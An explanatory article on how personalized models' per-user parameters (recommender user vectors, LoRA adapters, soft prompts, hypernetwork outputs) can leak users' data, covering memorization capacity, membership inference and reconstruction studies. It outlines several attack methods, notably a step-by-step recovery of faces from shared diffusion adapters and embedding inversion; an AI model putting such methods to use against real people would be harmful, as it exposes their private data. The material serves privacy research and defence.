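# Privacy leakage from learned per-user parameters in personalized models

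## What are per-user parameters, and who might get to see them?

A personalized model is a machine-learning model that gives different people different outputs for the same input. For example, a film site recommends different films to different visitors, and a speech recognizer uses different settings for each speaker's accent. One common way to personalize a model is to learn a small set of numbers for each person, called per-user parameters, alongside a much larger set that serves everyone, called shared parameters. Each user's parameters are learned from that user's data, and the model uses them only when it serves that user.

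Per-user parameters are learned from a person's ratings, messages or recordings, so they carry some information about those records. Someone who obtains the parameters, or only the outputs they produce, may be able to infer things about the person. How much they can infer depends on the model's design and on what they can see.

### User vectors in recommender systems

Matrix factorization is the simplest design and one of the oldest still in wide use. It became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition in predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009. The system gives every user a short vector, p, and every item a vector of the same length, q, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two position by position and adding up:

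predicted rating = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Take a user with the vector (2, −1) and three films with the vectors (2, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The predictions are:

- 2×2 + (−1)×0 = 4
- 2×2 + (−1)×3 = 1
- 2×3 + (−1)×1 = 5

The site would recommend the film with the predicted 5. Nobody decides in advance what the two positions in a vector mean. Training chooses the vectors that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual ratings across all the ratings the site has, usually with a penalty that keeps the numbers from growing large. Afterwards an analyst might notice that the films with a high second number are all horror films, and that this user seems to dislike them.

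Once the film vectors are fixed, the user's vector depends only on that user's own ratings. Suppose the user gave 4 to the film at (2, 0) and 1 to the film at (2, 3). Leaving the penalty aside, the vector (a, b) has to satisfy 2a = 4 and 2a + 3b = 1, and the only solution is (2, −1). The 5 is then a prediction about a film the user may never have seen. In this tiny system, two numbers belong to the user, and the other six are shared and learned from the ratings of everybody on the site. Real recommenders typically give each user a vector, also called a user embedding, of between a few tens and a few hundred numbers, which takes up a kilobyte or two at most.

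The vector (2, −1) can't be interpreted without the film vectors. Rotating every vector in the system by 90 degrees changes the user to (1, 2) and the films to (0, 2), (−3, 2) and (−1, 3), but the predictions are still 4, 1 and 5. Someone who steals only the user table therefore can't tell what the numbers mean. This protection is weak in practice, since whoever can take one table can often take the other.

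### Adapters, soft prompts and hypernetworks

A large language model has billions of parameters, far too many to copy for each customer. The usual solution is to take a pretrained base model, freeze it, and train a small add-on. The most popular add-on is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying by large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

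W′ = W + sBA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 128. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r × (d_in + d_out) numbers for each matrix W. For a square matrix 4,096 wide and a rank of 8, A and B hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The trained pairs of A and B for all the chosen matrices form an adapter.

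To give each user a private adapter, the system runs this training once per person. The base model stays frozen, the training data is that user's history (past reviews, posts or headlines, each paired with the request that prompted it), and the result is a file that the system loads when that user makes a request. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a version of this on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in which each user has 4.19 million parameters of their own. A rank-8 adapter on two square matrices in each of the model's 32 layers would have exactly that many. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they take up about 8.4 megabytes per person, or about 8.6 gigabytes for 1,024 people. The per-user adapters also sit on top of a backbone already adapted to the task, which users share and which has its own training data. Systems described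 as having "one adapter per user" usually share more than the untouched base model.

Adapters can be much larger than this. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 published adapters for seven common base models. The median rank was 16, and the median file for a base model with 8 billion parameters was 160 MiB, or about 42 million numbers in 32-bit format. Most of these adapters were presumably trained for tasks rather than individual users, so their sizes reflect what people find practical to train and store more than what personalization needs.

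A soft prompt is a lighter add-on. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word in its input into a vector. A soft prompt is a series of extra vectors placed before the input. These are trained directly, so they need not correspond to real words. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each come to 81,920 numbers, or about 160 kilobytes in 16-bit format. Users share the language model, but each has their own twenty vectors.

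Training an adapter for each person takes time and must be repeated whenever the person's tastes change. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network, avoids this. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the base model first summarizes the user's history. A search step adds the few past interactions most relevant to the current request, and a frozen text encoder turns the whole profile into a single vector. The hypernetwork takes this vector and a marker for a particular layer and matrix, and outputs the A and B for that matrix. Producing the full adapter takes one pass and is 33 times faster at deployment than training one from scratch. Once trained on a large and varied population, the hypernetwork can produce adapters for people who were not in that population.

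When a hypernetwork computes each adapter from a user's profile, the adapter still belongs to one user, but the system can discard it and compute it again, so the profile becomes the thing that needs protecting. Everything user-specific in the adapter has also passed through that one profile vector. The hypernetwork is a large shared component fitted to many people's private histories, which the plain one-adapter-per-user design does not have. *DPPM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further. It cuts a user's conversations into segments, encodes each one, merges the codes into a single memory and decodes that memory into an adapter, so the model can answer without any of the conversation in its prompt.

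At the small end of the scale, Sui and colleagues train only a code of eight numbers for each user. Nearly all the capacity is in shared components trained on other users' data.

| Design | Belongs to one user | Shared | Size of one user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | User vector | Item vectors, fitted to everyone's ratings | Tens to hundreds of numbers |
| Soft prompt | Trained vectors before the input | Language model | About 82,000 numbers (20 vectors, width 4,096) |
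| One adapter per user | A and B for each adapted matrix | Base model, often a task adapter too | 4.19 million numbers in the configuration of Sui and colleagues |
| Adapter from a hypernetwork | Generated A and B, and the profile behind them | Base model and hypernetwork | Same as any adapter of that rank |
| Small user code | Eight numbers | Base model and components trained on other users | 16 bytes |

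### Keeping text instead

Instead of learning per-user parameters, a system can store what it learns about a person as ordinary text. For each request, it picks the notes or old messages that seem relevant and puts them into the prompt. The companies behind the best-known assistants describe their memory this way. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files, sorted by topic, that the user can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude does not save information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process synthesizes a memory from a user's past ChatGPT conversations to give later chats context, and users can review and correct a summary. This updates an older system. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison reported Johann Rehberger's finding that ChatGPT kept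 a detailed summary of earlier conversations and inserted it at the start of each new one.

Learned parameters and retrieved text have different strengths. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared them on the same users with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by either training a private adapter on each user's history or adding the five most relevant passages from that history to the prompt. In a test of imitating how 50 authors write, the adapter raised the log-likelihood of each author's unseen text by 0.473 nats per token, making the words the author actually used about 1.6 times as probable. Retrieval raised it by only 0.060. Retrieval did better on questions about things the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The model with retrieval correctly answered that the subject had not come up 99% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the model with the adapter,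 or 53.3% when it got the same instruction to say when it didn't know. The rest of the time, the adapter model made something up. The adapter's gain in style was only 0.003 nats on Llama-3.1-8B, so the style result may hold only for some base models.

More important for privacy, the model with the adapter, with none of the history in its prompt, answered more than half of the questions about facts that were in the history, against 35% for retrieval. The weights contained personal facts that questions could extract, though the model mixed them with invented ones. Chen and colleagues found something similar with parameters generated by a hypernetwork. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests whether a model can use what it has learned about a person, their system scored 54.2%, while the same model with the full history in its prompt scored 33.0%. A larger model than their 4-billion-parameter one would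 probably read a long history better, but the parameters must have held more than a vague impression of the history to score higher than the full text did.

Tan and colleagues present adapters as more private than the text approach, which exposes user data to a central model. That is true if the training, or the hypernetwork, runs on the user's own device. If the provider trains the adapter on its own servers, it has seen the same history either way. Adapters do offer some protection against theft, because a thief can simply read a stolen text memory but needs some kind of attack to get anything from a stolen adapter. Text is easier to edit, since a user can open the file and delete the sentence about an allergy, and nobody can do this to an adapter's 4 million numbers. But even with text, deleting a record may leave behind data derived from it. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT keeps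 saved memories apart from the chat history, so deleting a conversation does not delete what the system saved from it.

### Where per-user parameters are in use

Recommenders are a clear example of models with per-user parameters. User vectors have been standard in recommenders for shopping, streaming and advertising since the Netflix Prize years.

There is little public evidence on whether language-model adapters are trained for individual users, and most of it suggests they are not. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 research systems for serving many adapters from one base model and found that the common open-source serving engines can load and unload adapters while running. But among the 47 systems that report how many adapters their main experiment used, the median was just 20, and Kliukovkin found no public log of language-model requests that records which adapter each request used. Kliukovkin also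 relays a production figure from the developers of one of these systems, LoRAServe: a single region hosted more than 1,000 adapters for the same model, and five of them received over 70% of the requests. Adapters that each belonged to one person would be unlikely to produce that pattern, which looks more like a few large tasks or customers.

Image generation is similar. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 22.3% of requests to one commercial service carried at least one adapter. Some of those adapters may reproduce one person's face and others a drawing style that thousands of people use, but the paper's figures do not separate the two.

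Among language-model companies, the closest thing to personal weights is a model trained for a whole organization. Engram, a startup founded in 2025, trains pretrained models on a customer's own information and combines this with notes and document search, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders imagine a world in which everyone has their own model that never stops training. Any existing attack results on adapters therefore mostly concern a design that researchers have built but that companies have so far used for tasks and teams rather than individuals. The results on recommenders concern systems that already hold vectors for very large numbers of people.

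### Five observers

Whether a set of numbers leaks depends on who is looking. Five kinds of observer matter, and they see very different things.

Someone who can only send requests to the personalized model and read the answers has black-box access. A personalized model normally answers its owner, but an assistant that replies to its owner's mail also gives every correspondent limited access, and a chatbot that someone has trained on their own writing and put online gives access to its users. Some interfaces return probabilities along with the text, which makes private information much easier to extract.

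Anyone who obtains the parameter file has white-box access. That could be a thief who has copied a phone's data, someone who finds a leaked storage folder, or any member of the public if the owner has uploaded the adapter to a sharing site. If the base model is open, they can load the adapter and run as many queries as they like, with no provider to notice or limit them. Someone with both the file and the shared parameters can therefore do everything a querier can, and can also examine the parameter values directly.

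The service provider normally has the shared parameters, every user's parameter file and the raw data, so it would learn nothing new by attacking the parameters. The provider matters as an observer when it lacks the raw data, either because the data never left the user's device or because the company deleted the records but kept the parameters trained on them.

A server can also take part in training without receiving the records. In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends back only the proposed changes to the parameters, which the server combines into a new shared model. This gives the server more information than the finished model would, because it receives a sequence of updates, each computed from a small amount of one person's data, and often knows which device sent each one.

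Finally, other users see only their own outputs. They have no access to anyone else's parameters, so they can learn about a stranger only through the shared part of the model, such as the film vectors, the hypernetwork or a task adapter. However, users may cooperate, and one person can open a thousand accounts and submit ratings from each that are chosen to make the shared part leak information about other users.

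A design that protects personal information from one observer may not protect it from another. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) propose, in *Separable Expert Architecture*, keeping all personal information out of the shared weights and in a per-user directory of 2 to 5 megabytes. They argue that attacks on the shared components then cannot recover personal information, which is right if those components contain none. But someone who steals a user's directory gets all the personal information the system holds about that user.

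### Three kinds of attack, and how to score them

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record, or any of a particular person's data, was in the training data. The attacker already has a candidate, such as a message or a film rating. With per-user parameters, the attacker's question is nearly always about a record. If a parameter file is labelled as Anna's, her data was clearly used to train it, but an attacker may still want to know whether that data included a certain message to her doctor. With shared parameters, the attacker may not know whether Anna's data was used at all. If the model was trained on the patients of one clinic, the answer is sensitive by itself because it can reveal that she was a patient there.

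Attribute inference means deducing a trait that a person did not disclose, such as age, accent or political leaning. The trait need not appear anywhere in the data. For example, a film site may never ask users their age, but the vector (2, −1) may be typical of people over sixty.

Reconstruction means recovering the training data itself, exactly or approximately. For example, an attacker might recover a user's ratings from their vector, sentences from an adapter, or a face from an image generator's add-on. The term here covers what Schneider and colleagues, like many authors, call model inversion and training-data extraction.

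A membership attack usually gives each candidate record a score, where a higher score means the record is more likely to be in the training data. The simplest score is how well the model predicts the record, since models tend to do better on data they were trained on. The usual summary of an attack is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

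The AUC can hide what matters most. Suppose two attacks, X and Y, each score the same four members and four non-members:

| Attack | Scores of members | Scores of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |

There are sixteen ways to pair a member with a non-member. In both attacks, the member has the higher score in twelve of those pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.75. The attacks differ when the attacker wants to avoid false accusations. With X, a threshold of 0.75 identifies two of the four members and no non-members. With Y, a non-member has the highest score, so any threshold that avoids false accusations identifies no one.

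This is why researchers also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack catches when its threshold is strict enough to wrongly flag only, say, 0.1% of non-members. Guessing would catch 0.1% of members at that setting. If an attacker has 10,000 candidate messages, 100 of which were in the training data, an attack that catches 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags about 20 members and 10 non-members, so two out of three flagged messages are members. An attack that catches 50% of members at a false-positive rate of 5% flags 50 members and 495 non-members, so fewer than one in ten flagged messages is a member. Measuring false-positive rates as low as 0.1% takes many non-members. With only a hundred, the smallest nonzero rate an experiment can observe is 1%.

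Attribute inference and reconstruction attacks need a different baseline, which is how well someone could guess without the parameters. If 80% of a site's users are under forty, an attack that gets the age group right 80% of the time may have learned nothing. Deng's experiment includes such a baseline. The base model, with no access to any history, correctly answered 6.5% of the 600 questions about the users. Any claim that an adapter leaks facts about its user should be judged against that rate.

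## How much of a user's data can the parameters hold, and can it be recovered?

The size of a parameter file limits how much information can be recovered from it, so an 8.4-megabyte adapter can't reveal more than 8.4 megabytes about its owner. The real limit is lower because training can't set every bit of every number freely, and researchers now have a way to measure that limit.

### Counting memorized bits

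Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can produce a piece of its training text without having memorized it. A model that has learned to add can give the right sum for two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, and a determined user can get a language model to print almost any string. They therefore trained models on random data, which general knowledge doesn't help to predict. If a model predicts a random sequence better than chance, it must have stored something about that sequence.

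Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied this method to adapters. Each of their training sequences consists of 64 random tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads) from a list of 2,048. It takes 11 bits to record one choice out of 2,048, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives a sequence the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. The memorized bits are the saving:

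memorized bits = 704 − (−log₂ p), or zero if this is negative

A model without any information about the sequence gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, so encoding the sequence takes 704 bits and the model's memorization score is zero. If training raises the probability of each correct token to 1/2, encoding takes only 64 bits, and the model has memorized 640 bits.

The total an adapter stores is the sum of the scores of its training sequences. To find the capacity, Tan, Du and Feng increased the number of sequences until this total stopped growing. One adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits when trained on 2,048 or 4,096 sequences and 653,000 bits when trained on 8,192, although the data grew from 1.4 to 5.8 million bits over that range. Random sequences that an adapter had not seen scored below 0.25 bits each, so the scores were measuring storage and not something else.

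Most of the measurements use a very small language model with 2.2 million parameters, because the readings settle only after hundreds of thousands of training steps. After 256,000 steps they were:

| Trained part | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
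| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt of 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

The three adapters with about 37,000 parameters differ mainly in which matrices they change. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which combine information from earlier positions in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately. An adapter on the MLP matrices directly changes the model's internal state at the position where it makes a prediction. An adapter on the attention matrices works through averages over earlier positions, which is probably why it stores a third less than an MLP adapter. The gap was much wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, where MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter and attention adapters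 stored 0.53. Attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate on that model, so better settings might narrow the gap.

These figures depend on the set-up. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same random-data approach on another family of transformers and found about 0.8. The largest model Tan, Du and Feng measured had 1.5 billion parameters. A rank-1 adapter on it stored 2.0 bits per parameter, and that figure was still rising when training stopped. Two bits per parameter is only a reasonable guess for a larger model.

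At that rate, the private adapters of 4.19 million parameters that Sui and colleagues evaluated would hold 8.4 million bits, or about 1 megabyte. That is roughly 175,000 English words at one byte per character, and a language model could fit several times as much in the same space because English is predictable. But these adapters change only attention matrices, the placement with the lowest capacity. At 0.53 bits per parameter, they would hold about 280 kilobytes, or some 45,000 words before any compression, which is enough for most people's history with an assistant.

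Capacity limits what the smallest designs can hold. A code of eight 32-bit numbers holds at most 256 bits, or 32 bytes, however it is trained, so it can't store a paragraph of the user's mail. It could still identify the user, since 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion.

A recommender's user vector lies in between. A vector of a hundred 32-bit numbers holds at most 3,200 bits. A list of 200 films from a catalogue of 20,000 takes about 1,600 bits to write down, so the vector has room for a person's whole viewing list.

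Very small sets of parameters can store text word for word if trained to do so. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), the language model GPT-2 memorized random orderings of bytes perfectly even though training could adjust only 1,000 numbers.

### What ordinary training stores

People don't train personal adapters on random tokens for 256,000 steps, so Tan, Du and Feng also measured what an adapter keeps when it learns a task. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes through 2,000 examples. Most of the examples showed a fictitious personnel record and asked for one field, such as the employee's ID. The model could therefore answer by reading the record, without memorizing it.

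Some of the training examples contained planted secrets. Each such example asked for a certain user's code without giving any record, and the code, a random number, appeared only in the target response. A model can answer such a question later only if the adapter has stored the number.

With supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the answers in the training data, the adapter stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones. Of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number, it stored 4.5 when the number appeared in one training example, 18.9 when it appeared in four, and 23.8 when it appeared in sixteen. The 2.6 bits missing after sixteen examples correspond to the model giving the correct number a probability of about one in six.

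GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, stored no bits of any secret. In GRPO the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward, so it can't reinforce an answer the model never writes. The model never wrote any of the eight-digit numbers. For each two-digit secret that appeared in 64 examples, it wrote 1,536 answers, at most ten of them correct.

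GRPO does store answers that a model often produces anyway. On three-digit addition, where the base model was already right 77% of the time, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with about 193 for supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy. Existing per-user adapters learn mostly by supervised training on a user's history, so the 92% and 60% results are more relevant to them.

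The addition task also shows that an adapter may use very little of its capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, this adapter had room for more than 4 million bits, yet supervised fine-tuning stored only about a tenth of a bit per training example. Addition follows a rule, so storing particular sums would have done little to reduce the model's error. No rule predicts a person's street address or the name of their medication, so training can reduce error on such details only by storing them. People also tend to mention these details more than once. This fits Deng's finding that a private adapter could answer more than half of the questions about facts in its user's history.

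### How much of an adapter is personal

Some of what a user's adapter learns in training would be there for any user. Sui and colleagues tried to measure this shared part. They took adapters that were each trained on one user's history and computed the change each one makes to a matrix, which is the product of B and A. Using the adapters of one group of users, they found the 32 directions in the matrix's 4,096-dimensional output space along which the changes were largest. They then measured how much of the energy of other users' adapters, meaning the sum of the squared entries of the change, lay along those directions.

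The overlap was between 54.1% and 67.9%, depending on the task, whereas 32 random directions would capture 0.78%. The overlap did not come from the adapter that all users share for the task, because removing that adapter's directions hardly changed it.

Sui and colleagues' measure shows that users' adapters point in similar directions, but the amounts along each direction can differ from user to user, so it does not follow that more than half of each adapter is impersonal. In the film recommender described earlier, all user vectors lie in the same two-dimensional plane, so two shared directions capture 100% of every vector, yet the coordinates (2, −1) are still entirely the user's own. Energy is also a poor guide to where the sensitive details are, because an eight-digit number takes only about 26 bits, which a small change to the weights can carry.

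In a control experiment, Sui and colleagues shuffled all users' training examples into groups of the same sizes and trained an adapter on each group as if it were a person. The directions from these invented users captured 38% to 54% of the energy of real users' adapters, so much of the overlap comes from the task and the training procedure. The remaining 14 to 21 percentage points appear only with directions from real users, and presumably reflect habits that many people share.

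Their own system, LINEUP, builds on this. It learns 32 small shared adapters, chooses and mixes a few of them for each request, and uses the eight-number user code described earlier as a final correction. It scored higher than private adapters on all six benchmark tasks. These tasks measure how well a system matches a person's preferences and style, for example when tagging films or writing headlines. They don't test whether it can recall a fact about the user, so they can't show that the private adapters' extra capacity held no such facts.

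Besides the eight numbers, LINEUP uses a user's history to choose among the shared adapters. It averages the vectors of all the words in the history and condenses the result into 256 numbers. On the film-tagging task, accuracy was 64.5% for the full system and 63.4% without the eight-number code. When the system picked its candidate adapters at random instead of using the history, accuracy fell to 49.7%, not far above the 47.0% of a model with no personalization. Most of the personalization therefore depends on the history features. The 16 bytes per user that Sui and colleagues report cover only the stored parameters. A provider also has to keep either the history or the 256 numbers, which would take another 512 bytes at 16 bits each.

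### From a user vector back to the ratings

Someone who steals a user's vector and the item vectors from a recommender can predict the user's rating for every item and rank the items by how much the user probably likes them. Items the user rated highly should be near the top, because training fitted the vector to those ratings. Many items the user has never seen should also be near the top, and the ranking doesn't distinguish them from the rated ones.

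The small film example shows how much of the history itself survives. The films have the vectors (2, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 1), and the user rated two of them. Without a penalty on large numbers, three different histories lead to the same user vector. A penalty changes this. The last column shows the vector that minimizes the squared errors plus the sum of the user's own squared numbers:

| The user's two ratings | Vector without a penalty | Vector with a penalty |
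|---|---|---|
| 4 for (2, 0) and 1 for (2, 3) | (2, −1) | (1.52, −0.61) |
| 4 for (2, 0) and 5 for (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (1.63, 0.05) |
| 1 for (2, 3) and 5 for (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (1.58, −0.56) |

In the middle column, the thief learns the person's taste but not which films they rated. In the last column, a thief who knows the film vectors and the penalty can compute the vector for each possible history and see which one matches the stolen vector. Real systems nearly always use a penalty, so a vector's exact values can reveal something about the particular ratings behind it.

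The method gives an exact match only if the system fitted the user vectors last, after the final change to the film vectors. A real catalogue also allows far too many histories to try them all, and if a user has more ratings than the vector has numbers, some histories may be practically indistinguishable. Checking whether a user rated one particular film is much easier, and is a form of membership inference.

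### From an adapter back to a face

An image generator's adapter is often easier to exploit than a recommender's vector because its purpose is narrower. With a method called DreamBooth, a user trains an adapter on three to six photos of one person and links them to a made-up trigger word. Any prompt containing that word then produces new pictures of the person. Users upload these adapters to sharing sites and may assume that the face is safe as long as the trigger word stays secret.

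Yao (2024), in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, showed that it isn't. The attacker in this study has the adapter and the public base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but neither the photos nor the trigger word. The attack has these steps:

1. The attacker collects public photos of other people and trains many adapters on them, one identity at a time. This gives pairs of adapters and the faces behind them.
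2. On these pairs, the attacker trains an encoder, a network that reads an adapter's 1.6 million numbers and outputs a vector in the form that the image generator normally receives from a text prompt.
3. The attacker feeds the stolen adapter to the encoder, loads the same adapter into the image generator, and gives the generator the encoder's vector in place of a prompt. The generator then draws the person.

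Training a new adapter for every encoder update would be slow, so Yao's encoder also receives the number of steps an adapter has been trained for. Every intermediate state of the adapter can then serve as a training example.

Yao trained the encoder on 5,000 people from a collection of celebrity portraits and tested it on others. A face-recognition model trained on the private photos recognized the right person in the attack's pictures with 0.99 accuracy, as high as for pictures made with the real trigger word. Two older attacks, which search for an input such that training on it would produce the same weights, reached between 0.01 and 0.03. The new attack worked nearly as well on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on objects such as a toy duck.

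The attack recovers what the person looks like, but not the photos. Yao argues that this is already a privacy breach, which seems right for a face. The attacker also needs public images of a similar kind, such as other faces when the target is a face. The attack relies heavily on the adapter, which is trained specifically to draw this one subject, so the encoder only has to find a substitute for the secret word. An adapter trained on thousands of messages about many topics has no single subject to recover.

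### Drawing text out with questions

The standard extraction test for a language model gives it the beginning of a training record and checks whether it continues correctly.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, mixed 1,304 medical records from 296 patients into a set of ordinary medical questions and answers, including 30% of the records ten times each. After training, they prompted the models with 10 to 500 tokens of a record and compared the next 50 tokens with the original. Models trained with LoRA reproduced up to ten times less of the records than models with every parameter trained. LoRA reduced memorization in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with little loss of accuracy, though the reduction was large for Llama 2 7B and much smaller for Mistral 7B.

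Models fine-tuned with LoRA still copied training records. Longer prompts and repeated records led to more copying. In the experiments where all the data was in one place, even the lowest copying rate was more than ten times that of a model not trained on the records.

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) found a larger difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. They trained versions of GPT-2 on scientific papers that appeared after the models' release, sampled 1,000 texts from each version and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When each training text appeared 20 times, more than half of the samples from a fully fine-tuned model paraphrased a training text. With LoRA, the rate stayed near zero.

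The two studies differ in what the attacker knows, which probably explains why one found some copying with LoRA and the other almost none. Wang and Li's attacker tries to extract any private data from an almost empty prompt, while Bossy and colleagues' attacker already has part of the record. Someone attacking a particular person's adapter will often be closer to the second case, because they may know the person's name, their doctor's name or how their letters usually begin.

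*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses a true-prefix attack, in which the attacker gives the model the text that came immediately before a private detail. A stronger version adds the detail's first character. The study applies the attack to tasks where the private details appeared only in the inputs, such as classifying health records. Training never taught the model to write these details, so an adapter's owner might assume they are safe.

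Memorization also depends on how the model is trained. According to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), language models trained with LoRA for 20 passes over the data still memorized a substantial amount of it, but joining several training examples into one long sequence dramatically reduced memorization. A personal adapter learns from a small history, and making many passes over so little data favours memorization.

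A model that copies none of its training data can still reveal what it trained on. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.775 for membership attacks on LoRA models, even with cautious training settings. LoRA compares well with full fine-tuning, but for designers of personalized models the realistic alternatives to LoRA are a smaller vector or a text memory.

### Vectors computed from text, and vectors that training finds

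The strongest reconstructions of text come from a different kind of vector, the text embedding. An encoder computes this list of numbers from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Systems that search a user's notes or old messages usually store one embedding per passage. Many designers have assumed that nobody can turn embeddings back into words.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this on commercial encoders. Their attack, adapted from a 2023 method called vec2text, uses two models. One guesses a text from the vector, and the other compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and revises the text, up to five times. Both models were trained on about 8.8 million short web passages that the attacker had run through the encoder. On an OpenAI embedding model, the attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions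 and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. On a Mistral embedding model, it recovered 31.6% and 18.5%, respectively.

All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, and the health-related ones were requests to an assistant, not clinical notes. Many may have followed stock patterns, such as asking about the symptoms of a disease, which would make them easier to guess. Even so, recovering nearly half of them exactly is a serious result, because many companies store such vectors without much protection.

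*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents an attack that removes the need to train a new attack model for each encoder. A language model writes candidate texts word by word, and at each step the attack keeps the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then prompts the model for sentences similar to the best candidate and repeats the search. On the opening lines of emails from the energy company Enron, the attack took about 30 seconds per email. One email congratulated a colleague on a promotion to "MD", and its garbled reconstruction included the congratulations, the promotion and the title. GPT-4, used as a judge, found leaked information in more than 80% of the reconstructions for every encoder, though the test was lenient and counted any reconstruction that revealed anything at all about the original.

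Both attacks require the ability to run the encoder on any text and compare the result with the stolen vector. Only some per-user parameters allow this.

Adapters from a hypernetwork like that of Tan, Zhang and colleagues come closest to the case Elaasar and Lopes studied, because the hypernetwork starts from an encoder's vector of the user's profile. Someone who steals that vector and knows the encoder faces the same kind of problem as their attacker. But the profile is much longer than 80 characters, so the thief would probably recover its main points and not its wording. LINEUP also computes its 256 history features from text by a fixed calculation. These features average over a whole history and ignore word order, so they should reveal topics better than sentences.

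Training finds the values of a recommender's user vector, a soft prompt or a privately trained adapter by gradual adjustment, without an encoder. In place of an encoder, an attacker can run the same training on a guessed history and compare the result with the target parameters. This takes a moment for a two-number user vector, and the last column of the film table uses it to distinguish the three histories. For an adapter, every guess requires a full training run, and two runs on the same history end with different values in A and B if they start from different random numbers. Yao's attack on image adapters avoids this by doing the training runs in advance, on public data, and learning the general relation between weights and faces. Doing the same for language-model adapters would require many realistic personal histories to train on.

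Training can nevertheless produce a vector from which someone can recover a text word for word. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, trained a soft prompt of one vector to make a frozen language model reproduce a given text. With Llama 3.1 8B, where the vector has 4,096 numbers, this worked for every text they tried, including sets of passages averaging 213 and 237 tokens. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it worked for only one of twenty passages of 1,000 characters.

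This agrees with the low capacity that Tan, Du and Feng measured for soft prompts. If Llama needs about 3 bits per token to encode ordinary prose, a passage of 213 tokens takes about 640 bits, or 0.16 bits for each number in the vector, close to their figure of 0.19. Because prose is predictable, a vector can reproduce a passage that long even at so few bits per number.

Sastre and Rosá trained a vector on a single text until it could reproduce that text. A soft prompt for personalization has to improve the model's predictions across a user's whole history, so training favours what many messages have in common. Sastre and Rosá's experiment shows that a file the size of a soft prompt can store a private letter, but it does not show that a soft prompt trained in the normal way does.

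### Stored bits and extractable bits

Tan, Du and Feng point out that their measurements describe what an adapter stores, not what a particular attacker can extract. To score a planted secret, they look up the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which an attacker wouldn't know. If the adapter has stored 4.5 bits of an eight-digit number, the model is about 20 times as likely to produce that number as it would be by chance. The probability is still only about one in four million, which is no help to someone guessing blindly. It could greatly help someone with a shortlist of ten numbers, since the real one would tend to stand out.

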